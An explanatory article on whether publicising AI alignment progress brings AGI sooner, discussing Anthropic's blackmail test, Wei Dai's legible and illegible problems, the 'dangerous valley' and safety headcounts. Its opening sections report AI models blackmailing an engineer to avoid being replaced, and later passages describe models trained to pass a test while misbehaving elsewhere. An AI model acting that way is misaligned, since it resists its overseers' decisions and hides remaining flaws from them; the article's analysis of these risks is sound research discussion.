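# Whether publicising alignment progress speeds up AGI development

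## What the question asks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Some of the people who care most about this work worry that news of its successes may lead developers, investors and governments to think AI is under better control, and so to build and deploy it faster. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, might then arrive sooner, leaving less time to work on unsolved problems. Critics reply that too few people hold back because of safety concerns for such news to change the pace, or that researchers should publish their progress even if it does speed up development.

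### An announcement in May 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped its Claude models from resorting to blackmail in a test, a well-known failure that had come to light a year earlier. As Fortune (2025) described the test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to the internal email of a fictional company. The messages showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, while no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test.

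Anthropic's researchers first trained a model on scenarios that closely resembled the test, with examples in which the AI behaved well. Across three such tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They then got the same improvement from a far smaller set of conversations in which a human user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

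A rival laboratory has a practical reason to read this. Fortune (2025) reported that when researchers ran the blackmail test on other companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta blackmailed in 80 percent of runs, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as often as Opus 4. The rival's engineers might copy the training method. Its managers might decide that their own agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) are closer to release than they had thought.

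After hearing of alignment progress, an investor who had marked down companies that sell AI agents might put money into them. A student might choose alignment as a field where effort gets results, or might take a job making models more powerful because other people seem to have the danger under control. A regulator might postpone a rule, or might conclude that developers can fix whatever is tested for, and so demand more tests. Evidence about how hard alignment is could matter a great deal to governments. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if clear evidence showed alignment to be about as hard as the Apollo programme, far more money for safety research would be justified, and if it showed alignment to be impossible, an enforced pause would be the only rational course.

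All of these reactions are conjecture, and the announcement is not evidence that anyone changed course. News about alignment can also lower confidence. Fortune reported that Anthropic met a backlash on social media when it first disclosed the behaviour in 2025, with some people saying the results make users distrust the model.

### Terms

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users or society as a whole. Capabilities are the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them, regardless of its goals. For example, a model that can write a convincing threat has that capability even if it never writes one.

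Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. The glossary defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is a stricter standard than "most intellectual work". Timelines are estimates of when someone will build AGI, and to "advance" or "shorten" them is to make AGI arrive sooner.

Development means training and improving a system. Deployment means putting it to use, either in public or inside the company that built it. Internal deployment matters here because AI developers use their own models to write code and assist with research.

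"Alignment progress" is ambiguous. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals called alignment. Task reliability means that a system does what its users or developers want. Social judiciousness means that deployed systems do not create or worsen undesirable social trends. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue goals contrary to human interests and escape human control. A developer can report real success at task reliability without any reduction in the danger of takeover, and a reader who sees only the word "alignment" may not notice the difference.

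### Progress, publication and publicity

People who argue about whether alignment research speeds up AI often fail to distinguish between making progress, publishing it and publicising it. A team makes progress when it finds a way to align systems better, publishes when it gives others enough detail to use the method, and publicises when it tells a wide audience that the method worked.

In the blackmail case, the first model with a perfect score came out about seven months before the detailed recipe. That model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released in October 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published on 8 May 2026, described the sizes of the datasets, the six steps that produced the advice conversations, and an experiment that removed steps to see which ones mattered. The most important was the last, in which Claude rewrote each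 answer to fit the principles Anthropic had set for it. Without it, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent. The publicity came through other channels. A social media thread and a public-facing blog post accompanied the technical one, according to Ars Technica (2026) in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, and The Next Web reported that the company had eliminated the behaviour from its production models.

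A developer could instead have kept the recipe secret and advertised the score, which would have changed what people believed without giving rivals anything to copy. Or it could have published the recipe for specialists without promoting it to the press.

Publicised results can also overstate progress. Kutasov and Jermyn's team warn that training a model on scenarios close to a test may reduce misbehaviour on the test without making the model much better behaved elsewhere, and that this makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. They disclose that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike those it was trained on. The first model in the run of perfect scores had therefore been trained on scenarios close to the test. Later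 models' scores are better evidence because Anthropic did not train those models on such scenarios.

Anthropic says in its public post that fully aligning highly intelligent models is still an unsolved problem, and that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own. A few months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged the progress on blackmail and described four other kinds of failure found in new simulations with models from several developers. Someone who reads only the headline about the zero blackmail rate misses these qualifications.

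### The technique effect and the reassurance effect

Alignment work could speed up AI through a technique effect, in which the method itself makes systems more useful or easier to build. For example, a model that invents fewer facts is better aligned in the sense of task reliability, and it is also a better product. Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object to such work because it makes the system more competent without changing its aims. The best-known candidate for a technique effect is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

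In the reassurance effect, news of alignment progress leads decision-makers to believe that the risk has fallen, so they go faster. Suppose a company's board reads about the blackmail test and forbids AI agents to send email without human approval. A year later, the board reads that current models score zero and lifts the rule. Its members don't need to understand the training method to make this decision, and they would make the same one if the score were misleading.

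These effects need different evidence and different precautions. A laboratory can benefit from a useful technique without telling anyone about it, but reassurance can speed up development only if it reaches someone who was holding back because of the risk. Keeping a technique's details private slows down rivals who would copy it, but does not change the impression left by a triumphant press release. Anthropic's announcement could have had both effects at once, so even a clear acceleration afterwards would not show which of them caused it.

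### From deployment to development

In the example of the board, reassurance leads to more deployment. It does not follow that AGI comes sooner, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model of this competition. A laboratory has an amount of computing power K and divides it among customers, safety research and capability research. If x is the share that goes to capability research, the frontier of capability F advances at the speed

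dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F, and ε measures how strongly research speed responds to computing power. With ε at one half, a laboratory must quadruple its research computing to double its speed.

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Suppose demand rises and the laboratory increases the customers' share to 70 percent by taking computing power from capability research. The capability research share halves to 25 percent and research slows by about 29 percent (one minus the square root of one half), so in the short run more deployment slows development.

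Revenue can reverse this. If the new customers pay for enough chips to double K, capability research returns to its old speed, and any chips beyond that make it faster than before. Gan's model doesn't include this effect, because its computing power doubles every six months regardless of the number of customers. Investment has a similar effect but sooner, because investors who expect sales can pay for chips before the sales arrive.

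The remaining link is the use of AI in AI research, which doesn't require customers. A company that trusts its models to edit code and run experiments has deployed them internally, where they contribute to development. Gan represents this contribution with φ(F), under which research goes ten times as fast with the scenario's most advanced model as with its earliest, given the same computing power. The blackmail test is relevant here because it was about autonomous agents, and trust in them matters a good deal for this kind of work. Safety research could speed up too, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that safety is harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

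### Why the date matters

People who expect AGI to bring dangers that nobody yet knows how to handle want time to work on them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, researchers have less time with systems at each capability level before the next level arrives. According to Gan's summary, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2026 that slower capability gains could add a year or two for alignment, testing and the study of what happens inside models.

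Gan's scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends, 18 months later at full speed, with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1 percent at the end, safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Under these assumptions, gaining or losing a few months matters. But the figures come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

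Extra time also brings risk. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a slower laboratory reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but spends more months at that level, exposed to the danger its current systems pose. Delay reduces overall risk only if the added knowledge lowers risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

### Researchers who held work back

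The worry about speeding up AI has affected what researchers publish. The fullest account is a polemical 2023 post, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. Its main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on alignment. In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

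The caution extended to private conversation. The post quotes someone who later admitted that "we were overly cautious". They had feared that MIRI's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. They concluded that they had had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. The post also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who encouraged researchers in interpretability (the study of how models work internally) to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. Two writers at the research group Convergence Analysis advised colleagues to prefer safer topics and to consider carefully whom they told.

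The post argues that this habit does more harm than good. Its reasoning is that anyone who works out how to align a general intelligence will learn something about how to build one, so researchers who avoid every idea with implications for capabilities will avoid the promising ones. Secrecy also keeps alignment research from the engineers who build the most advanced systems.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the post exaggerated, and he doubted that what MIRI withheld was alignment research. He defended withholding ideas case by case. He sees no reason to publish early those ideas that, if true, people will necessarily discover on the way to AGI, since someone else will publish them sooner or later and he can discuss them freely then.

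The post shows that one institute kept most of its results private and that several respected figures recommended similar caution. It does not show that the hidden work would have sped anything up, or estimate how much research went unpublished. The fears it quotes about alignment research all concern the technique effect, the spread of ideas that could make AI more powerful. Reassurance comes up only in the comments, where one reader compares AI developers with fossil fuel companies. Critics say those companies win public tolerance and capital for new projects because people see them paying for carbon capture research. The reader suggests that AI companies could use their safety departments and published papers in the same way.

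## The argument that visible success brings AGI sooner

People who fear the reassurance effect rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The people who decide whether to build and release advanced AI hold back while safety problems they can see remain open.
2. News of alignment progress convinces them that those problems are closed.
3. They then train and deploy advanced AI sooner than they otherwise would have.
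4. Other dangerous problems, which they cannot see, remain open, and researchers have less time left to work on them.

If all four hold, publicised progress can leave everyone in more danger even when the progress is real. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. A careful executive who waits until her staff have dealt with every problem on her list will still release too early if the list is incomplete. The argument also applies when open problems only delay work rather than stop it. If an open problem delays a release by three months, news of a solution can remove that delay.

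Some researchers have reacted to good news as the second premise describes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Neither man decides when a company releases a model, and both may have judged the evidence correctly.

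On the fourth premise, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligning individual models would not make society safe. Agents individually trained for alignment can still do harm collectively, and rare failures in one system can add up when millions of people use it.

### Wei Dai's legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and a long-standing contributor to AI safety, makes the argument most fully in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted on LessWrong on 4 November 2025. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well go ahead with deployment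 before it is solved. Dai acknowledges that real problems lie on a spectrum between the two.

When readers asked for examples, he said that for most AI companies the legible problems include models helping terrorists build biological weapons and models saying they want to wipe out humanity. He suggested that for xAI the most legible problem was probably "wokeness". He was reluctant to name illegible problems because he expected most readers to dismiss an example or fail to understand it, but a few days later he listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that human morality may largely be a by-product of competition for status, and that the results would be frightening if powerful AI acted on it. Others are that AI could corrupt people by giving them enormous power or manipulate them without anyone intending it, and that economies of scale after AGI could concentrate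 resources in very few hands.

Dai's central claim is that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The value is low because, under the first premise, leaders will wait for a solution anyway, so a researcher who finds one only brings the release forward and does not prevent a dangerous one. The value becomes negative if the earlier release leaves too little time to solve the illegible problems. Dai compares such work to capabilities research, which also brings the release forward.

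Dai concludes that the most important thing to do with an illegible problem is to make it legible, and that succeeding is "almost as good as solving it". Leaders who hold back because of the problems they can see will then hold back because of this one too. More researchers and funders will also notice it, since they tend to miss the same problems leaders do. Dai ranks this above trying to solve an illegible problem directly, because few people are likely to solve a problem that hardly anyone understands, and a developer who doesn't recognise the problem has no reason to build the solution into a product.

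Dai had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad when he heard that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised that he really wanted them to work on problems that most people could not yet see. A reader pointed out that someone inside Anthropic could make such problems legible to its employees. Dai agreed and hoped that Carlsmith would do so.

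Dai applied the same reasoning to campaigns against building AGI. A reader had suggested that MIRI was already following his advice, since it had shifted from research to warning the public. Dai replied that MIRI focused too heavily on the danger of a misaligned AI taking control. He argued that if someone made an alignment breakthrough, the public and policymakers would think MIRI's case no longer held and see no reason to keep holding AGI back, even though many illegible problems would remain.

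This warning applies to anyone who asks for a pause and gives misalignment as the only reason. One remedy is to give several reasons. Dai suggested another remedy in his follow-up post, which came out of a discussion with a reader, Will Petillo. Decision-makers may never understand every illegible problem, but campaigners could persuade them that such problems probably exist, so that they know it is risky to make large decisions about AI based only on the visible ones.

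### An example with invented dates

Suppose a company wants to release a very capable system that has two serious problems. The visible one is that the system sometimes deceives its users, and the company's leaders refuse to release it until researchers have fixed this. The hidden one is that long use of the system slowly changes people's moral views in ways they would have rejected at the start. Nobody at the company has noticed this, and the few outsiders working on it will need until 2032 to fix it. The dates are invented.

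| Case | Release | Hidden problem solved | Years in use with the hidden problem open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress on deception | 2030 | 2032 | 2 |
| Breakthrough on deception | 2028 | 2032 | 4 |
| Breakthrough on deception, and leaders learn of the hidden problem before 2028 | 2032 | 2032 | 0 |

In each case the leaders release a system that no longer deceives its users, so the breakthrough does not make the release safer in that respect. It does double the time people spend using the system while the hidden problem is unsolved. If each of those years carried a 5 percent chance of irreversible harm, the total chance would rise from about 10 percent to about 19 percent. In the last case the outsiders have solved nothing by 2028, but they have gained four years by making the problem visible, which is why Dai values this almost as highly as a solution.

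In the first two cases the release comes before the solution. If the harm happened as soon as the system was released, the breakthrough would only change the year of the harm. The argument is stronger when nobody knows how long the hidden problem will take to solve. Suppose the solution is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2026 and the start of 2038, which keeps the average at 2032. The chance that it arrives by the start of 2030 is one in three, and the chance that it arrives by the start of 2028 is one in six, so releasing the system two years earlier halves the chance that the solution is ready.

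The result depends heavily on the first premise. If the leaders would have released the system in 2028 whether or not it deceived people, as several of Dai's readers thought likely, the breakthrough would remove a danger without changing the date. The result also depends on whether the two problems are connected. According to Dai, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, replied that solving a visible problem can be a necessary step towards solving a less visible one. If the breakthrough on deception brought the solution to the hidden problem forward from 2032 to 2029, people would use the system for only one year with the hidden problem unsolved, and the breakthrough would have done good despite the earlier release.

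### Replies from John Wentworth and other readers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with much of Dai's post but was not very worried that progress on legible problems would give people unfounded confidence. He was more concerned that the methods people use on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, with RLHF as his main example. This separate objection would apply even if nobody heard about the results.

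When Dai asked why he did not worry about both, Wentworth said he was suspicious of the form of the argument, which treats a change that is plainly good in itself as something to avoid because other people will respond to it badly. He said the standard reply is "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to deal with the bad response instead of giving up the good change. He did not fully endorse either reply, and accepted that a suspicious argument can still be correct.

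Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form. Wentworth saw a difference, because capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous, whatever anyone else does. Dai replied that some of them only produce theory. He added that even a finished system does harm only if people respond badly, for example by deploying it too early or failing to secure it. People who work on capabilities could also say that good things are good, since everyone eventually wants an AI that is both safe and highly capable.

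Dai's answer shows that his argument's dependence on how other people react is not enough reason to dismiss it, but it does not show that alignment and capabilities research are equally exposed to bad reactions. Successful alignment work makes a given system less dangerous, while capabilities work tends to make it more dangerous. Alignment progress therefore does net harm only if the reaction to it outweighs this direct benefit, and the analogy does not show how strong that reaction is.

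Dai added that once a problem becomes legible, work on solving it can quickly turn from beneficial to harmful if other illegible problems remain. He thought organisations should be ready to change direction when this happens and resist the momentum that keeps people on a topic. A reader replied that Dai was treating legibility as all or nothing. The reader argued that many problems are partly legible, and that trying to solve them is probably a good way to make them clearer.

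Anthropic's work on blackmail supports this reply. By trying to solve the visible problem, its researchers discovered a less visible one, that a model can do well on the test without behaving much better elsewhere. But the publicity was mainly about the perfect score, so although the project made the second problem clearer to specialists, it may have hidden it from everyone else.

Another reply was that researchers can often make the most progress on legible problems. Once a danger appears in models that researchers can experiment on, they can try a remedy, measure the result and try again. On this view, the best time to work on a danger is shortly before AI can cause it, when the danger will probably be legible. Dai had limited his claim to equally tractable problems. If legible problems are usually much more tractable, that condition will rarely hold, and his ranking gives less guidance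 about what to work on.

Dai also claimed that making problems legible does not bring AGI closer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) had given a reason to doubt this two years earlier. To persuade people that AI is dangerous, campaigners usually have to persuade them that it will be powerful, and some listeners then want to build it first. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic started their companies partly because they were concerned about large-scale risks. However, the paper suggested that further warnings might add little to this effect, because AI's potential power already got so much public attention.

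### Andrew Critch's version

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in June 2024 that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines". His main reason was that companies use any better method of getting an AI to do what they want almost as soon as it exists. An AI that does what customers want helps them ship products, and one that does what developers want helps them build internal tools. Profits and better tools then speed up the next round of development.

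He gave three examples of alignment advances that could help someone build unsafe AGI:

- An AI that obeys its user's intentions can serve as a coding assistant on the project.
- Interpretability tools help developers understand the model they are building, so they work faster and may race harder.
- An AI trained to tell the truth gives reliable answers to technical questions, including questions about how to build AGI.

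All three are technique effects, and so is the general point about products and internal tools. Interpretability could also cause a reassurance effect if a company's leaders looked inside a model, found nothing alarming and approved its release, but Critch did not make that argument. He came closer to describing a reassurance effect when he warned that large alliances blur words such as "alignment", "safety" and "existential safety" to attract supporters, which makes it easier to mistake success at one for success at another.

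The view that alignment makes AI more useful has good support. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) calls safety and alignment AI capabilities that matter more as people use AI for higher-stakes tasks. Guest and colleagues also describe how alignment could speed up AI development by making AI more profitable, and they give a case in which interpretability research helped capabilities directly. A team that found a way for models to handle longer texts wrote that the work would not have been possible without inspiration from interpretability research. But Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries add much, since many people are already trying to make AI more capable. Critch's "almost always" therefore seems more plausible as a claim about the direction of the effect than about its size.

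Critch advised technical researchers to work out who will use their ideas and for what. He did not conclude that they should stop their work or keep it secret. He was happy with how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public, because it helped people come to terms with AI. He also thought that an earlier AGI could sometimes be safer. If AGI comes late, so much computing power may already be available that its abilities jump suddenly, a danger called a compute overhang.

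Critch describes effects of the alignment techniques themselves, so silence about their success would do little to prevent those effects. Only Dai's argument gives a reason to worry about publicity.

### Earlier warnings

Several people had published large parts of Dai's argument before he did. After his post attracted wide attention, he said nobody had yet pointed him to an earlier explicit discussion of its logic. He found it remarkable that no one had written it down in two or three decades of serious discussion of AI risk.

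*Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, a forum post from August 2017 or earlier, considers an AI that has learned human values well enough to be useful but not well enough to be safe. Its example is a towel-folding robot that has a 1 in 100 million chance, each second it runs, of deciding to take over the world. The robot would have about a 73 percent chance of passing a year of safety tests, and on average it would turn dangerous after about three years. A company that sold a thousand of them could expect the first takeover attempt after about 28 hours. The post suggests that without the partial success at teaching the robot values, developers might have left the job undone or used a safer, less capable design.

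The clearest early statement of the reassurance effect is in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a paper reporting its own success. Zou, Phan and colleagues developed ways to find the patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and to change the model's behaviour by altering those patterns. This kind of method improved a model's accuracy on a test of truthfulness by 18 percentage points. They concluded that researchers were now making some progress on deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own.

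An appendix contains a risk sheet, a standard set of questions about how a piece of research affects existential risk. One question is how the work might hasten general capabilities or the onset of catastrophic risks. The team answered that people may become less concerned about deceptive alignment, and that this "may encourage AI developers or countries to race more intensely". In the previous answer, they wrote that the work does not broadly improve general capabilities because it leaves the underlying model fixed, so the speed-up they described would come from reassurance rather than from the technique. They were speculating in response to a question about possible downsides, and they offered no evidence that anyone had raced harder as a result.

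Guest and colleagues described how alignment progress could increase danger even when the developer understands the risk, and called this the "dangerous valley". A developer does not deploy a very badly aligned system, because an accident would ruin the developer too. It does deploy a very well aligned one, which is also good for society. In between, the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but too dangerous for deployment to be good for everyone else. This happens because the developer keeps much of the profit while other people bear most of the harm, which economists call an externality.

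Invented figures show how wide the valley can be. Let p be the chance that deployment leads to a catastrophe. The developer expects to earn $10 billion from deployment and would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, so deployment pays if

p < 10/100 = 10 percent.

Society as a whole would gain $50 billion and could lose $50 trillion, so deployment is good for society only if

p < 50/50,000 = 0.1 percent.

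The valley covers risks between 0.1 and 10 percent. If alignment researchers reduce the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld. Society's expected loss rises from zero to $2.5 trillion, against a gain of $50 billion. Further progress that took the risk below 0.1 percent would make the release worthwhile for everyone, so the valley is as much a reason to finish the alignment work as to avoid starting it.

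Guest and colleagues noted that regulators, and a public that pressures companies, can enter the valley too. A training run can also be dangerous before anyone deploys the result, so a developer can enter the valley when deciding whether to start or continue one. This makes the valley more relevant to when AGI arrives.

They thanked David Krueger, an AI researcher, for improving their understanding of the problem. Krueger (2023) called it the "ditch of danger" in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk that December. He said nobody has much incentive to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system starts to do many useful things, though imperfectly and in ways nobody understands, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge while it is still untrustworthy. He imagined a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.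 With about eight billion people alive, each such decision would cause an average of 8,000 deaths. Krueger said he would like to think he would refuse, but that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very quickly.

In the valley and the ditch, decision-makers see the remaining danger and accept it because others will bear most of the harm, whereas in Dai's argument they cannot see it. A developer in the valley already knows the risk, so explaining it again will not help. Guest and colleagues recommended licences that let a regulator block deployments too risky for society. Dai's leaders would wait if they knew what was wrong, so informing them might be enough.

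Guest and colleagues came closer to Dai's argument in discussing a false sense of security. Alignment methods might make today's systems very safe without working on more capable ones, and society might then see no need for precautions against the later systems. Their example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, whose behaviour made more people aware of alignment problems without doing much harm. Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to make it less blatantly misaligned, and Guest and colleagues thought the company's failure to do so may have been good for the world. In a footnote, two years before Dai's post, they made most of his argument when they added that developers might fix some of a system's dangers while the people who approve its release fail to realise that others remain.

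But they drew a different conclusion from it. They expected that outside audits, clear statements about whether a method will still work on more capable systems, and the ability to withdraw a system after release could limit the problem enough to make supporting alignment highly beneficial. Dai turned the warning into a rule for choosing research topics, under which the value of solving a problem depends on whether decision-makers can already see the problem.

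One of Dai's readers thought even this rule was familiar, and pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. As the reader understood it, Shlegeris chose problems that AI companies were not yet working on but would recognise as important by the time they were ready to deploy AI powerful enough to transform society. Researchers who follow this approach can accept much of Dai's logic and still work on technical alignment. They expect more capable AI to expose many of the problems without a campaign, as Sydney's behaviour did, and want to have solutions ready when that happens. Dai doubts this will work for the philosophical problems on his list, such as what AI should do if human morality is itself unreliable.

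## The argument that too few people are involved for it to matter

Few machine learning researchers work on AGI safety, and people who doubt that publicising alignment progress speeds up AGI development draw two arguments from this. The first is that such a small field can't do much to make AI more capable, even by accident. The second is that an industry with so few people working on safety is hardly holding back over safety concerns, so good news about alignment would remove little restraint.

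The headcount argument applies only to the technique effect, because progress in a tiny field could still reassure every executive in the industry. The no-restraint argument applies only to the reassurance effect, since a company that has never delayed anything for safety can still benefit from a better training method.

### A ten percent limit

A LessWrong commenter made the headcount argument in 2024, in reply to someone who wanted safety researchers to publish less. The commenter estimated that more than ten times as many people were working on AGI or capabilities as on safety, and assumed for simplicity that both groups were equally able. On those figures, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10 percent even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work full time. Safety researchers who stay in their own field help capabilities only as a by-product, so their contribution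 should be smaller. If they stopped publishing, the effect on safety research could be much larger, for example halving its speed.

The limit can be written as

extra capabilities progress = m · S/C

where S is the number of safety researchers, C is the number of capabilities researchers, and m is how much a safety researcher would add to capabilities compared with an average capabilities researcher. The commenter set m at 1 and S/C below one tenth.

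If AGI were ten years away, a 10 percent faster pace would bring it forward by about 11 months, and in Gan's model a gain or loss of even a few months matters. The headcount argument is therefore convincing only if the true speedup is well below 10 percent.

### Counting the researchers

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner made an often-repeated comparison between about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people doing machine learning research. He took the 300 from someone else's estimate and guessed the 100,000, based partly on the 30,000 people who had attended a single conference in 2021. He was trying to recruit people into alignment and did not discuss whether their work would speed up AI.

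A 2025 count on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that safety organisations had about 600 full-time technical staff and another 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. Its compiler searched for organisations with an AI tool and then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. Readers thought the result was too low. One of them, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many people do safety work at places that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites a higher estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at universities and large AI companies.

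Counting authors gives an even larger number. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched the literature for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45 percent of the papers matched only safety terms. If the authors divide in the same proportion, roughly 9,200 people have written about AI safety, though this includes anyone who co-wrote even one paper on it.

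CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. It counted people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI tools in other jobs.

The table shows how much each group of safety researchers would add to the capabilities workforce if all of them switched and m were 1. The calculations use 3,000 for "several thousand".

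| Safety researchers | Number | Added to 100,000 | Added to 519,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's figure, 2023 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Technical staff at safety organisations, 2025 | 600 | 0.6% | 0.12% |
| 80,000 Hours' broader estimate | 3,000 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Authors of safety papers | 9,200 | 9.2% | 1.8% |

Every figure is below 10 percent, and most are far below it. At 0.6 percent, AGI that was ten years away would arrive about three weeks sooner. The safety counts cover the whole world while CSET's count covers one country, so the shares in the last column would be smaller in a worldwide comparison.

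The ratio does not seem to have changed much lately. By the same compiler's estimates, technical safety staff doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also doubled over that period, from 2,671 to 5,286. Paper counts are only a rough guide to the number of people, but this growth suggests that Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 is now too low.

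### Where the sum fails

Many of the people in CSET's count probably build or maintain ordinary commercial systems and don't affect when AGI arrives. The researchers who do affect it are concentrated in a few companies, where safety staff can make up a larger share. In 2023 Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that 7 of OpenAI's approximately 400 people were on its team for aligning superhuman systems, and that alignment researchers made up 10 to 20 of more than 1,000 people at DeepMind and 20 to 30 of somewhat over 100 at Anthropic. If 25 of 100 people at Anthropic had moved from alignment to capabilities, the rest of the company would have grown by a third.

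Safety staff are still few in absolute terms. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and wrote that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which suggests a few hundred. If only 5,000 people worldwide (an invented number) did most of the work that brings AGI closer, 300 more would add 6 percent, ten times the 0.6 percent in the table.

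The assumption that m equals 1 is also doubtful, because researchers differ widely in what they achieve. With 600 safety researchers and 100,000 others, m would have to be about 17 to reach the 10 percent limit. That is hard to believe of a whole field, but a single method could account for most of the field's contribution. In the 2024 exchange, the other person gave the example of RLHF, saying it had turned OpenAI's text predictors into a generally useful product.

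The commenter was sceptical of that example, but accepted that safety researchers could speed up AI substantially if their discoveries did far more for profits and capabilities than work aimed directly at those goals. The commenter thought this unlikely, and found it more plausible that people who care about safety had brought AGI closer by doing capabilities research themselves. If so, these people have had more influence than one would expect from the size of the safety field, but keeping quiet about alignment results would not have reduced that influence.

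But chips are scarce. Ten percent more researchers sharing the same computing power would probably produce less than 10 percent more progress, since some would be waiting to run experiments. The commenter's limit is therefore more likely to hold than the simple sum implies.

The headcount argument is a good reason to expect the average alignment project to do little for capabilities. It doesn't rule out a rare project with a large effect, so a developer deciding whether to release a particular method needs to assess that method's own effect.

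The number of researchers hardly matters for the reassurance effect. Suppose five companies are each delaying a release by three months because of the same unsolved problem. An announcement that the problem is solved could end all five delays, whether five people or five hundred did the work. The change in pace depends on how many decision-makers hear the news, how many believe it, and how long they would otherwise have waited.

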